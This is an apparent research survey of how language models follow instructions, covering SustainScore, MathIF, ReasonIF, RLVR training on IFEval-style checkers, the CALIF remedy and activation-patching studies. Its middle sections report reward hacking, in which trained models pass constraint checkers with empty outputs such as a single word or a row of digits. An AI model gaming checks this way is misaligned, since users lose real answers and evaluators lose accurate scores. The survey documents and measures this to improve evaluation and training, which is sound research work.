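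The reported losses were much larger, at 55–75% for most models and 35% for the frontier group, when the distractor was to reverse the answer and alternate its case. Digits have no case, but reversing still changes most answers with more than one digit (1250 becomes 0521), so the instruction isn't really a distractor for them. The large losses therefore probably reflect trouble with reversing.

A cleaner version of the test uses instructions that the model is known to be able to meet. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model had solved. From each successful response they extracted five constraints that it already met: length, a keyword, style, structure and method of solution. They added these to the question and asked the same model again. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share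 of the solved questions that the model still solves.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics kept | Multi-step questions kept | Code kept | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

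The models have similar IFEval scores but differ more in the share of programming problems they still solved. GPT-4.1 mini solved only half of the problems it had solved before. Qi and colleagues required between one and 16 keywords in solutions to mathematics problems. Eight models met over 94% of the keyword requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems, a loss that a benchmark scoring only the constraints would not measure.

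Qi and colleagues checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the results by paraphrasing mathematics problems to the length of the constrained versions. The drop from paraphrasing was not small relative to the effect they were measuring, although they call it negligible. Qwen3-32B still solved 95.5% of the problems it had solved originally when they were paraphrased, and 91.3% when constraints were added, so about half of its loss appeared without any added constraint. For four of the other five models in this check, the share was also about half or more.

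A manual check of 200 constraints also found that 2.5% didn't match the response they came from. With five constraints per prompt, about 12% of prompts would contain at least one that the original response didn't meet, assuming errors are independent. These errors might make some problems harder, but they can't explain a loss of half the code problems. The extra instructions seem to interfere with solving the task, though the effect for mathematics is smaller than in the headline figures.

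### Constraints on mathematical solutions

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, became common in 2025. Their developers trained them largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models still follow instructions while solving a mathematics problem.

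MathIF, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, has 420 prompts. They took 90 problems from each of four datasets, which range from the school problems of GSM8K to olympiad problems, and added 60 from the AIME, an American competition. They wrote 15 constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language, a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The program checks the constraints and the final answer separately.

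| Model | All constraints met | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 open models but met every constraint on only about half the prompts. Size predicted performance poorly, and Qwen3-4B beat a model with 70 billion parameters. Most models also solved fewer problems when the prompt contained constraints, which agrees with the SustainScore results. The drops were largest in models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

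Fu and colleagues argue that models face a trade-off between following instructions and answering correctly. One piece of evidence is that, in four models they examined, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than those that were only correct or only compliant. This is weak evidence, because a model that usually fails at each task will rarely succeed at both, even without a trade-off. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the problems and met all the constraints on 17.1% of the prompts. If the two were independent, 5.4% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 26.2% only correct and 11.7% only compliant.

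The training experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on long written solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the share of prompts with every constraint met fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, also raised the mathematics score and lowered compliance to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer raised compliance to 14.5%, which suggests that part of the loss comes from what the training rewards.

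### Constraints on the reasoning itself

MathIF constrains the response, while *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) constrains the reasoning text that comes before it. A user might want this text in their own language, for example, or short enough to keep costs down.

Their benchmark pairs each of 300 mathematics and science questions with one of six instructions: write in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, use JSON, use only capitals, or avoid commas. In one version of the prompt, the instruction applies to the model's reasoning. In the other, the model must also explain its reasoning in the visible response, and the instruction applies to that explanation.

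Six open models followed instructions 57.3% of the time on average in the visible response but 15.6% in the reasoning text. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest rates, at 78.7% and 25.0%. No model reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals.

Models followed the language instruction most often, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time. The lowest score for any model was just over 27%, but a model that always reasoned in English would score 27% even if it ignored the instruction, because 14 of the 52 language prompts asked for English. The word limits also have a baseline, because Kwon and colleagues set them so that GPT-OSS-120B would meet them 20% of the time without any instruction. The other models usually reason at greater length, so they would meet the limits less often by chance.

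The wording of the prompt may explain some of the gap. The instruction is "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", which a model could apply only to the explanation it shows the user. A long reasoning text also has more places for a stray comma than a short explanation. But misunderstanding the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause. In Kwon and colleagues' example, DeepSeek-R1 is told to reason in under five words, and its reasoning begins with a longer remark that the user wants under five words.

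Training can make a model's reasoning follow instructions more often. Kwon and colleagues edited the reasoning in 953 of GPT-OSS-20B's own responses so that nearly all of it complied, then trained the model on the results. After about a quarter of the examples, compliance in the reasoning text rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. After all of them, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. Ordinary training does little to encourage this compliance because the reward usually depends on the final answer.

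### Whether longer reasoning weakens compliance

In MathIF, responses with longer reasoning broke more constraints. Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could be the cause. In ReasonIF, models similarly complied less on datasets where they solved fewer questions. Kwon and colleagues report that this pattern remains after they control for reasoning length, but each correlation is based on only five datasets.

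Fu and colleagues therefore changed the length of the reasoning directly. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On GSM8K problems, the model met fewer and fewer constraints as they raised the number of forced extensions from two to eight. This rules out difficulty as the cause, but repeatedly making a model continue after it has finished a simple problem is not much like ordinary long reasoning.

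They also trained the same model with different limits on response length. It met all the constraints on 19.0% of prompts with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 16.4% with about 2,000, 16.9% with about 4,000, and 14.3% with about 8,000. The difference between the shortest and longest limits is 20 prompts out of 420, and the decline isn't steady.

One possible explanation is that the instruction is far away by the time the model writes its answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, though its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder added no new information, so the model was already able to meet many of the constraints it had broken. Xu and colleagues found no sign of forgetting over four to ten turns of conversation, but models may still forget instructions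 over thousands of tokens of their own reasoning.

Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions even when there is no mathematics to solve. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared responses to IFEval prompts with and without an instruction to think step by step. Thirteen of 14 models did worse when they reasoned. The share of constraints met fell from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 86.5% to 79.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They read the responses and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter six times. It hurt when models concentrated on the content and forgot a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one, such as an English note in a response that had to be in another language.

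The large losses came from asking models to reason, which also adds an instruction to the prompt. Models with built-in reasoning lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance, contrary to Fu and colleagues.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* makes the best-controlled comparison, testing the same Qwen3 models on the same IFEval prompts with reasoning switched on or off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which the models met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. In the Hunyuan family, it raised the scores of three models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left the fourth unchanged.

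These small averages hide larger changes in both directions. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. Some of them would probably have switched after any harmless change to the prompt, and there is no such baseline for comparison. But the changes followed a pattern:

| Type of constraint | Examples | Change with reasoning, Qwen3 | Change with reasoning, Hunyuan models |
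|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and planning | number of words, frequency of a letter | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 points |
| Exact form | no commas, all capitals, exact ending | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 points |

The paper sorted the constraints into these groups after the Qwen3 results were known, so the pattern in those results partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan results are a fair test because the groups were already fixed, and all four models showed the same split.

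Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from the length of the final answer, since a longer answer has more places for a comma. Among pairs of answers with similar word counts, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the answers whose length changed most, so it may understate the loss. The length of the reasoning was only weakly related to success, and for exact-form constraints longer reasoning went with slightly more success.

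In other recent results, reasoning improved instruction following. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's average instruction-following score from 74.3 to 78.4. Qwen3.5 27B, a 2026 model, also did much better on Xu and colleagues' tasks when it reasoned. Reasoning may help more on those tasks because their constraints are more intricate than "no commas".

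Researchers have also trained models for instruction following and reasoning at once, and the results cast doubt on an unavoidable trade-off between the two. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on instructions that take some reasoning to work out, and the models improved on five instruction-following benchmarks and on tests of logic and mathematics. *LsrIF* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on instructions with a logical structure, which raised its IFEval score by 9.8 points. That model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it belonged to the group that lost most in MathIF.

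## 2025–2026: Training on the templates and what the scores then mean

A checker takes little compute to run, so developers can use it to train models as well as to test them. A program that checks whether a response has 400 words and no commas, for example, can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Several developers now train models this way, often on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests. A high IFEval score may then reflect training on those 25 types, and is weaker evidence that the model would follow a new one.

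### How a checker becomes a reward

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its developers added constraints from IFEval's list to instructions from an existing training set, which gave 14,973 prompts, and mixed these with the same number of mathematics problems. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the checker awards 10 points if the response passes and none if it fails. Training then makes rewarded responses more probable. It also subtracts a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting away from the starting model.

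Most later studies use GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Some developers give partial credit, so a response that meets two of three constraints scores 2/3. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers used the same checker for training and evaluation, with partial credit in training and all-or-nothing scoring on IFEval and IFBench.

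The reward doesn't depend on whether the response answers the request. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work. Do not use any commas." A careful explanation without commas gets the same reward as the single word "Vaccines", which is the easier way to avoid commas. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls responses that pass the checker but fail the task "accepted errors" and points out that rewarding them reinforces them.

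### Old constraints and new ones

RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's IFEval score only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4%. To find out whether such scores carried over to other constraints, the developers wrote IFEval-OOD, a test with 52 new ones.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6% | 26.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2% | 27.8% |
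| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0% | 34.5% |

*Tulu 3* concludes that models "generally overfit to IFEval". The gap alone can't prove this, because the new constraints may be harder. One of them requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which people would also find difficult.

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the developers trained a version of the 8B model without a set of synthetic examples, some of which were designed to teach precise instruction following. Without them, the model's IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, while its score on the new constraints hardly changed (from 17.6% to 18.0%). The examples had evidently helped the model a lot with IFEval's constraints but not measurably with others.

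*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into IFBench. Cousin prompts vary IFEval's existing constraints, but IFBench replaces them with 58 new types. For example, a response might have to contain exactly five numbers, use only words whose lengths are prime, or have two statements for every question. Most of the 300 prompts combine the new constraints with real user requests left out of the public version of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. People checked that each constraint suited its request.

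In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues also attribute this gap to overfitting, but they deliberately included challenging constraints in IFBench, so an unknown part of the gap is again due to difficulty.

They also released IFTrain, a separate set of 29 constraint types with checkers, for training. Their training prompts combined these types with IFEval's, with up to five or six constraints per prompt. The table shows the effect on the Tülu 8B model. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a language model to compare Tülu's responses to ordinary requests with GPT-4 Turbo's.

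| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench suggests that training on some constraints helps with others, but part of the gain may come from similarities between the training constraints and the supposedly "unseen" test constraints. One training template requires a keyword as the *m*th word of the *n*th sentence, and IFBench contains the same template. Another requires a palindrome, and an IFBench template requires ten.

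Other experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues show that the gains from training can be specific to the constraints and values a model practiced. When they added more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, the IFEval score rose, but the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. They also varied the parameter values, in one case training models on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing them on limits of 1 to 20. Training on values outside the test range consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the same range, while training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well. A limit of 40 sentences rarely forces a model to shorten its response, so training on it may have taught the model little about limits.

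By mid-2026, the top scores on IFBench were 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, according to *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of independent test results from Artificial Analysis. It is unclear how much of this progress would carry over to new constraints, because the training constraints and their checkers are public and developers can train on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, reports training on constraints from both IFEval and IFTrain. Even the best model failed about half of the longer conversations that Xu and colleagues built from IFBench constraints.

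A close match between training and test can be useful in research. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training on 56,339 prompts whose constraints all come from IFEval's 25 types, so that differences in results reflect the reward method rather than a mismatch between checkers. But after such training, an IFEval score measures how well the model follows constraint types it was trained on.

### Passing the checker without answering

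In one prompt, Pyatkin and colleagues gave a trained model a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should lower its prices to earn the most profit. The prompt also requires the response to have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords such as "shoulder", and highlight six sections. The model repeated the five required words in bold and did not mention the flowers.

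This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how often it happens by writing trap prompts that invite known shortcuts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a model takes the shortcut if it copies "<<title>>" instead of writing a title. When only programs supplied the reward, the trained model's shortcut rate on these prompts peaked at 65.7%. The rate in everyday use is probably much lower, because ordinary requests give fewer chances to take such shortcuts.

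Guo, Liang and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each response fulfilled the intent of the instruction, and gave the reward only if it did. They report that this reduced the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A model trained without this check took more shortcuts but scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0% compared with 87.4% for their best model trained with it.

Commercial-scale models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models each IFBench request twice, once alone and once with its constraint. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. All the models did well on the requests alone. Adding the constraint lowered their ratings, and the models that met the most constraints tended to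 lose the most.

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that earned an average rating of 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this response full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00. The model could write the explanation, and an explanation could easily have included five numbers, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of skill or an impossible constraint.

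A lower rating doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model. The judges rated depth and creativity without considering the constraint, and some constraints make a good answer much harder to write. Under two of IFBench's 58 constraint types, the model must ignore the request or not answer it, so a response that complied would get a very low rating. Comparing models before and after training is more informative, because the constraints are the same for both.

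Yoon and colleagues ran this comparison in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8B Tülu model. They trained on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met rose on average from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in all five settings, on average from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

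The two constraint types that rule out an answer can explain little of this fall. If the 300 prompts are spread evenly over the 58 types, those two account for about 3% of them. Even if the rating on every such prompt had dropped from 10 to 1, the average would have fallen by only about 0.3 points rather than 1.55.

Quality ratings also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. In one of these prompts, the user asks what a piece of Python code does and says not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences, which passed the checker and was rated 7. After training, it responded with the single word "config", which also passed but was rated 1.

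A judge that prefers long answers could exaggerate such losses, but the drop in length can be measured without a judge. The average response from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

### Two bounds on likelihood

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), starts from a simple piece of probability. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the response. By Bayes' rule,

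*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

A good response therefore has to satisfy the constraint (the first factor) and be a plausible response to the request alone (the second). The checker's reward depends only on the first factor.

The starting model can be used to estimate the second. Given the request without the constraint, it assigns a probability to each token of the response, and the average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the response's likelihood. This averaged −1.50 for the original Qwen3-1.7B responses, or a typical probability of about 22% per token. After ordinary RLVR it was −5.91, or about 0.3% per token. The starting model is very unlikely, for example, to answer a question about a flower shop with a string of bare keywords.

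Simply rewarding high likelihood creates a new shortcut, because a model assigns high likelihood to phrases it has already repeated. When Yoon and colleagues tried it, responses grew to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive. Quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the checker's reward alone.

CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraint and one to the request alone. The likelihood of the first is the lower bound, and the likelihood of the second is the upper bound. Both are measured as answers to the request alone. Suppose the bounds for a prompt with one constraint are −2.0 and −1.0. Responses that meet the constraint then earn these rewards:

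| Likelihood of the response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −5.0 (below both bounds) | 1.0 | it meets the constraint but may have neglected the request |
| −1.5 (between the bounds) | 1.1 | it meets the constraint and answers at least as naturally as before |
| −0.5 (above both bounds) | 0 | it is suspiciously predictable |

The bonus is only 0.1, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so when several meet the constraint, those that also look like answers score higher.

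Averaged over the five settings, CALIF met the constraints on 34.64% of prompts, with a quality rating of 4.59. It preserved the original quality but achieved only about 43% of ordinary RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. Part of RLVR's additional gain came from responses like "config", so users lose nothing without that part.

Removing either bound for Qwen3-1.7B shows what each one does:

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Tokens per response |
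|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Very short responses still earn the bonus without the lower bound, and responses become longer and more predictable without the upper bound. Increasing β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, was a poor substitute. When β was high enough to restore quality to 3.98, the model met constraints in only 23.00% of prompts.

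Pyatkin and colleagues had tried a different remedy in 2025. They used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer, to raise the reward for good responses that passed the checker and lower it for poor ones. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, but its IFBench score reached only 30, compared with 44.6 without the reward model, so this remedy also lost most of the gain on new constraints.

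CALIF needs no reward model or judge, which saves compute. However, likelihood measures whether an answer is typical of the starting model, and a typical answer can be wrong. Yoon and colleagues explicitly assume that the starting model already answers the request well, which is doubtful for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Still, they found gains on three benchmarks that score responses against lists of criteria, including some about content. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with only 14 for ordinary RLVR.

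### Putting the content into the score

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at the company AI21 Labs changed the task instead of adding a bonus. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, requires a model to write a document on a topic from Wikipedia and specifies what the document must cover. Most tasks include an outline with constraints on individual sections. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must describe the event's origins, explain its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German.

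This example also shows the risk of generating constraints automatically, because the software that builds the tasks doesn't check a task's constraints against one another. The writer has to use the English word "tournament" three times in a German text, although the German word is "Turnier".

Programs check the language, keywords, emoji and capital letters, and a language model judges content, tables, lists and code. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other constraints make up the remaining 90%. The sampling rules suggest that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content could get nearly half marks, because about half of the constraints in the 90% share are program-checked ones such as keyword counts. Goldstein and colleagues, who set those rules, argue that such a response would score close to zero. Even nearly half marks would be much less than the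 full marks it would get on IFBench.

LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks in ten groups. Eight groups use outlines, and the other two apply every constraint to the whole text, as IFEval and IFBench do. The table shows average scores for five of the 17 models.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
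| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

No model scored above 0.85 in either of the whole-text groups. These tasks have far fewer constraints in total, so the number of constraints can't explain why the strong models did worse on them. Even among tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one model scored significantly lower when the constraints applied to the whole text. Part of the reason may be that these constraints conflict more often. Ten constraints spread over several sections seldom conflict, but a text that must be entirely in capitals and also include working code may be impossible to write.

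DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered Yoon and colleagues' request with a row of digits, has one of the highest averages on LIFT-Bench. LIFT-Bench prompts list the required content, so a response that omits it breaks an explicit constraint. The model may neglect a request mainly when the prompt states the constraint precisely but the request only in general terms. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for their results to settle this.

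The judged part of the score is only as good as the judge, Gemma-4-31B. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. Its macro-F1 over constraints met and not met was 0.73. This average hides a large difference:

| Human verdict | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Met (227) | 221 | 6 |
| Not met (78) | 45 | 33 |

The judge almost never rejected good responses, but it accepted 58% of those that people had rejected. Its F-score was 0.90 for constraints met and 0.56 for constraints not met, so the scores of 0.95 and above may be too high. Goldstein and colleagues greatly improved the judge by giving it only the passage the constraint applied to. When the same judge was given the full prompt and document, it accepted 292 of the 305 pairs, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.54.

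They also released LIFT-Train, a training set made with the same software, and compared it with IFTrain. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, before and after 180 steps of training on each set. Scores on the last two benchmarks are based on expert criteria or human-written questions.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
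| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

The IFTrain run confirms the collapse that Yoon and colleagues found. The median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the full reward. No responses did both after training on LIFT-Train, even though its prompts, judge and checkers came from the same source as the test and could have rewarded shortcuts of their own. A version of LIFT-Train that used only whole-text constraints also kept responses at a normal length, so including content in the reward probably prevented the collapse.

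But LIFT-Train doesn't solve the problem of practice. Training on it raised the LIFT-Bench score by 40 points and the scores on the two outside benchmarks by less than one point each. Over the same ten groups of tasks, Claude Fable 5 averages 0.83, about a point above the trained Qwen2.5-7B, but these close scores don't mean that the two models are about equally good at following instructions. LIFT-Bench scores are comparable only between models that haven't trained on its templates, and the same is true of IFEval and IFBench.

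### When to trust a program's verdict

Checking responses with programs takes little compute, gives the same verdict every time and avoids bias toward particular writing styles. The evidence on model judges also favors programs. Gemma-4-31B accepted more than half of the faulty responses in the LIFT comparison, and the plain GPT-4.1 judge in Su and colleagues' test accepted an even larger share. Xu and colleagues found that scores also change with the choice of judge. A tested program is clearly better for checking a word limit or a ban on commas, even though audits have found checker errors.

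The objection is that a response can pass and still be useless. Evidence for this includes the drop in quality on prompts that models already passed, the one-word explanation of the Python code, and the responses that got shorter in two independent studies. None of this shows that the programs checked the constraints incorrectly, but it is a mistake to treat their results as a measure of how well a model followed the whole instruction.

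Training results also favor using both programs and a judge. *VerIF* (2025) reports the effect of removing either one from the reward. The last column shows CFBench, which scores responses against checklists.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and judge | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Judge only | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Programs only | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Removing the programs lowered only the IFEval score, while removing the judge lowered both scores, even though programs alone determine the IFEval score. Some developers now use broader rewards even for constraints that programs can check. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes using the same yes-or-no reward, based on a rubric (a list of criteria), to train on both these constraints and multi-turn conversations.

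The easiest safeguard for an evaluation is to also give the model each request without its constraint. This requires one more response per prompt, and a program can measure the change in length without a judge. The designer could then read the responses that became much shorter under the constraint, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro went from a full explanation to a row of digits.

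## 2026: What happens inside a model that follows an if–then instruction

Checking a model's response doesn't show how the model produced it. This matters for if–then instructions because a model can reach the right answer in several ways. Suppose the instruction is to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. A model that outputs "dog" for 7 may have compared 7 with 5, copied the answer from a similar worked example, or simply tended to output "dog". The Turking Test's noun conditions had the same weakness, since a model could often ignore part of a condition and still list the right nouns.

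One remedy is to ask for intermediate results. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 426 programs into step-by-step instructions in plain English, which models had to carry out in writing, without running code. The models had to report the final output and counters, such as how many times an if-branch had applied. GPT-5 got every output right for 93.43% of the instructions, but every output and counter right for only 84.98%. So when GPT-5 got every output right, it still got at least one counter wrong about one time in eleven. For GPT-4o, it was about two times in five. Some of these errors may be counting slips by a model that otherwise followed the steps correctly.

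Another remedy is to add a version of the question in which the condition doesn't hold. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement. For example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most frontier models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model may recommend driving because of this requirement or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. Each question therefore had a counterpart without the requirement. Llama-4 answered 79.2% of the original questions correctly but only 50.5% of the counterparts, so some of its correct answers to the original questions probably came from a cautious default.

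Both remedies still rely on the model's output. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for a representation of the condition there, and templates make this much easier.

### Copying activity from one prompt to another

A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and check whether the answer changes.

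*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two prompts about landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second to confirm that the model normally answers "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information to change the answer.

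The result of activation patching depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" reveals where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt reveals where it handles the language. A template lets the designer change one part of a prompt and keep everything else the same. The result still applies only to the kind of prompts tested. An activation that is sufficient to change the answer also may not be necessary to produce it, because another part of the model may do the same job.

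*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) applied patching to short templated instructions. One template asks for the first or last letter of a word. For "moonlight", the two prompts differ only in the keyword "first" or "last", and the answers are "m" and "t". In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, replacing the activation at that keyword in an early layer usually changed the answer, but after a certain layer it hardly ever did.

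They interpret this layer as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The drop shows more directly that later layers no longer need the keyword's position, perhaps because the model has already copied the information elsewhere. Their control experiment can't settle which interpretation is right, because its result was guaranteed. It patched tokens that came before the keyword and were identical in both prompts. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the patched activations were also identical and swapping them changed nothing.

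This design is also ambiguous because changing "first" to "last" changes the answer from "m" to "t". A patch that produces "t" may have transferred the instruction or just the letter.

### Four prompts that separate the condition from the answer

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, solved this problem for if–then rules. Their main template gives the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number. They filled the template from a fixed bank of 250 items and translated it into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, keeping the answer words in English. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B.

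Each item has four prompts, which use either the normal rule or one with "dog" and "cat" swapped, and a number that either meets the condition or doesn't. The swap changes the required word but not the judgement behind it, like swapping the label words in sentiment tests.

| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog | 7 | true | dog |
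| New number | dog | 3 | false | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat | 7 | true | cat |
| Both changes | cat | 3 | false | dog |

In the first two prompts, "true" always goes with "dog" and "false" with "cat". In the last two, the pairing is reversed, and this is what makes the test informative. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the activation at the last token of each of the other prompts into the base run, one layer at a time. The base run would normally output "dog". What it outputs after the patch depends on what the copied activation carries:

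| Activation copied from | Output if it carries the condition | Output if it carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| New number | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | dog | cat |
| Both changes | cat | dog |

In the last row, the correct answer is "dog" for both the base prompt and the prompt with both changes. If copying an activation from the changed prompt into the base prompt makes the model answer "cat", the activation must have carried information about the condition rather than the answer word. The model then applied the base prompt's rule to that information.

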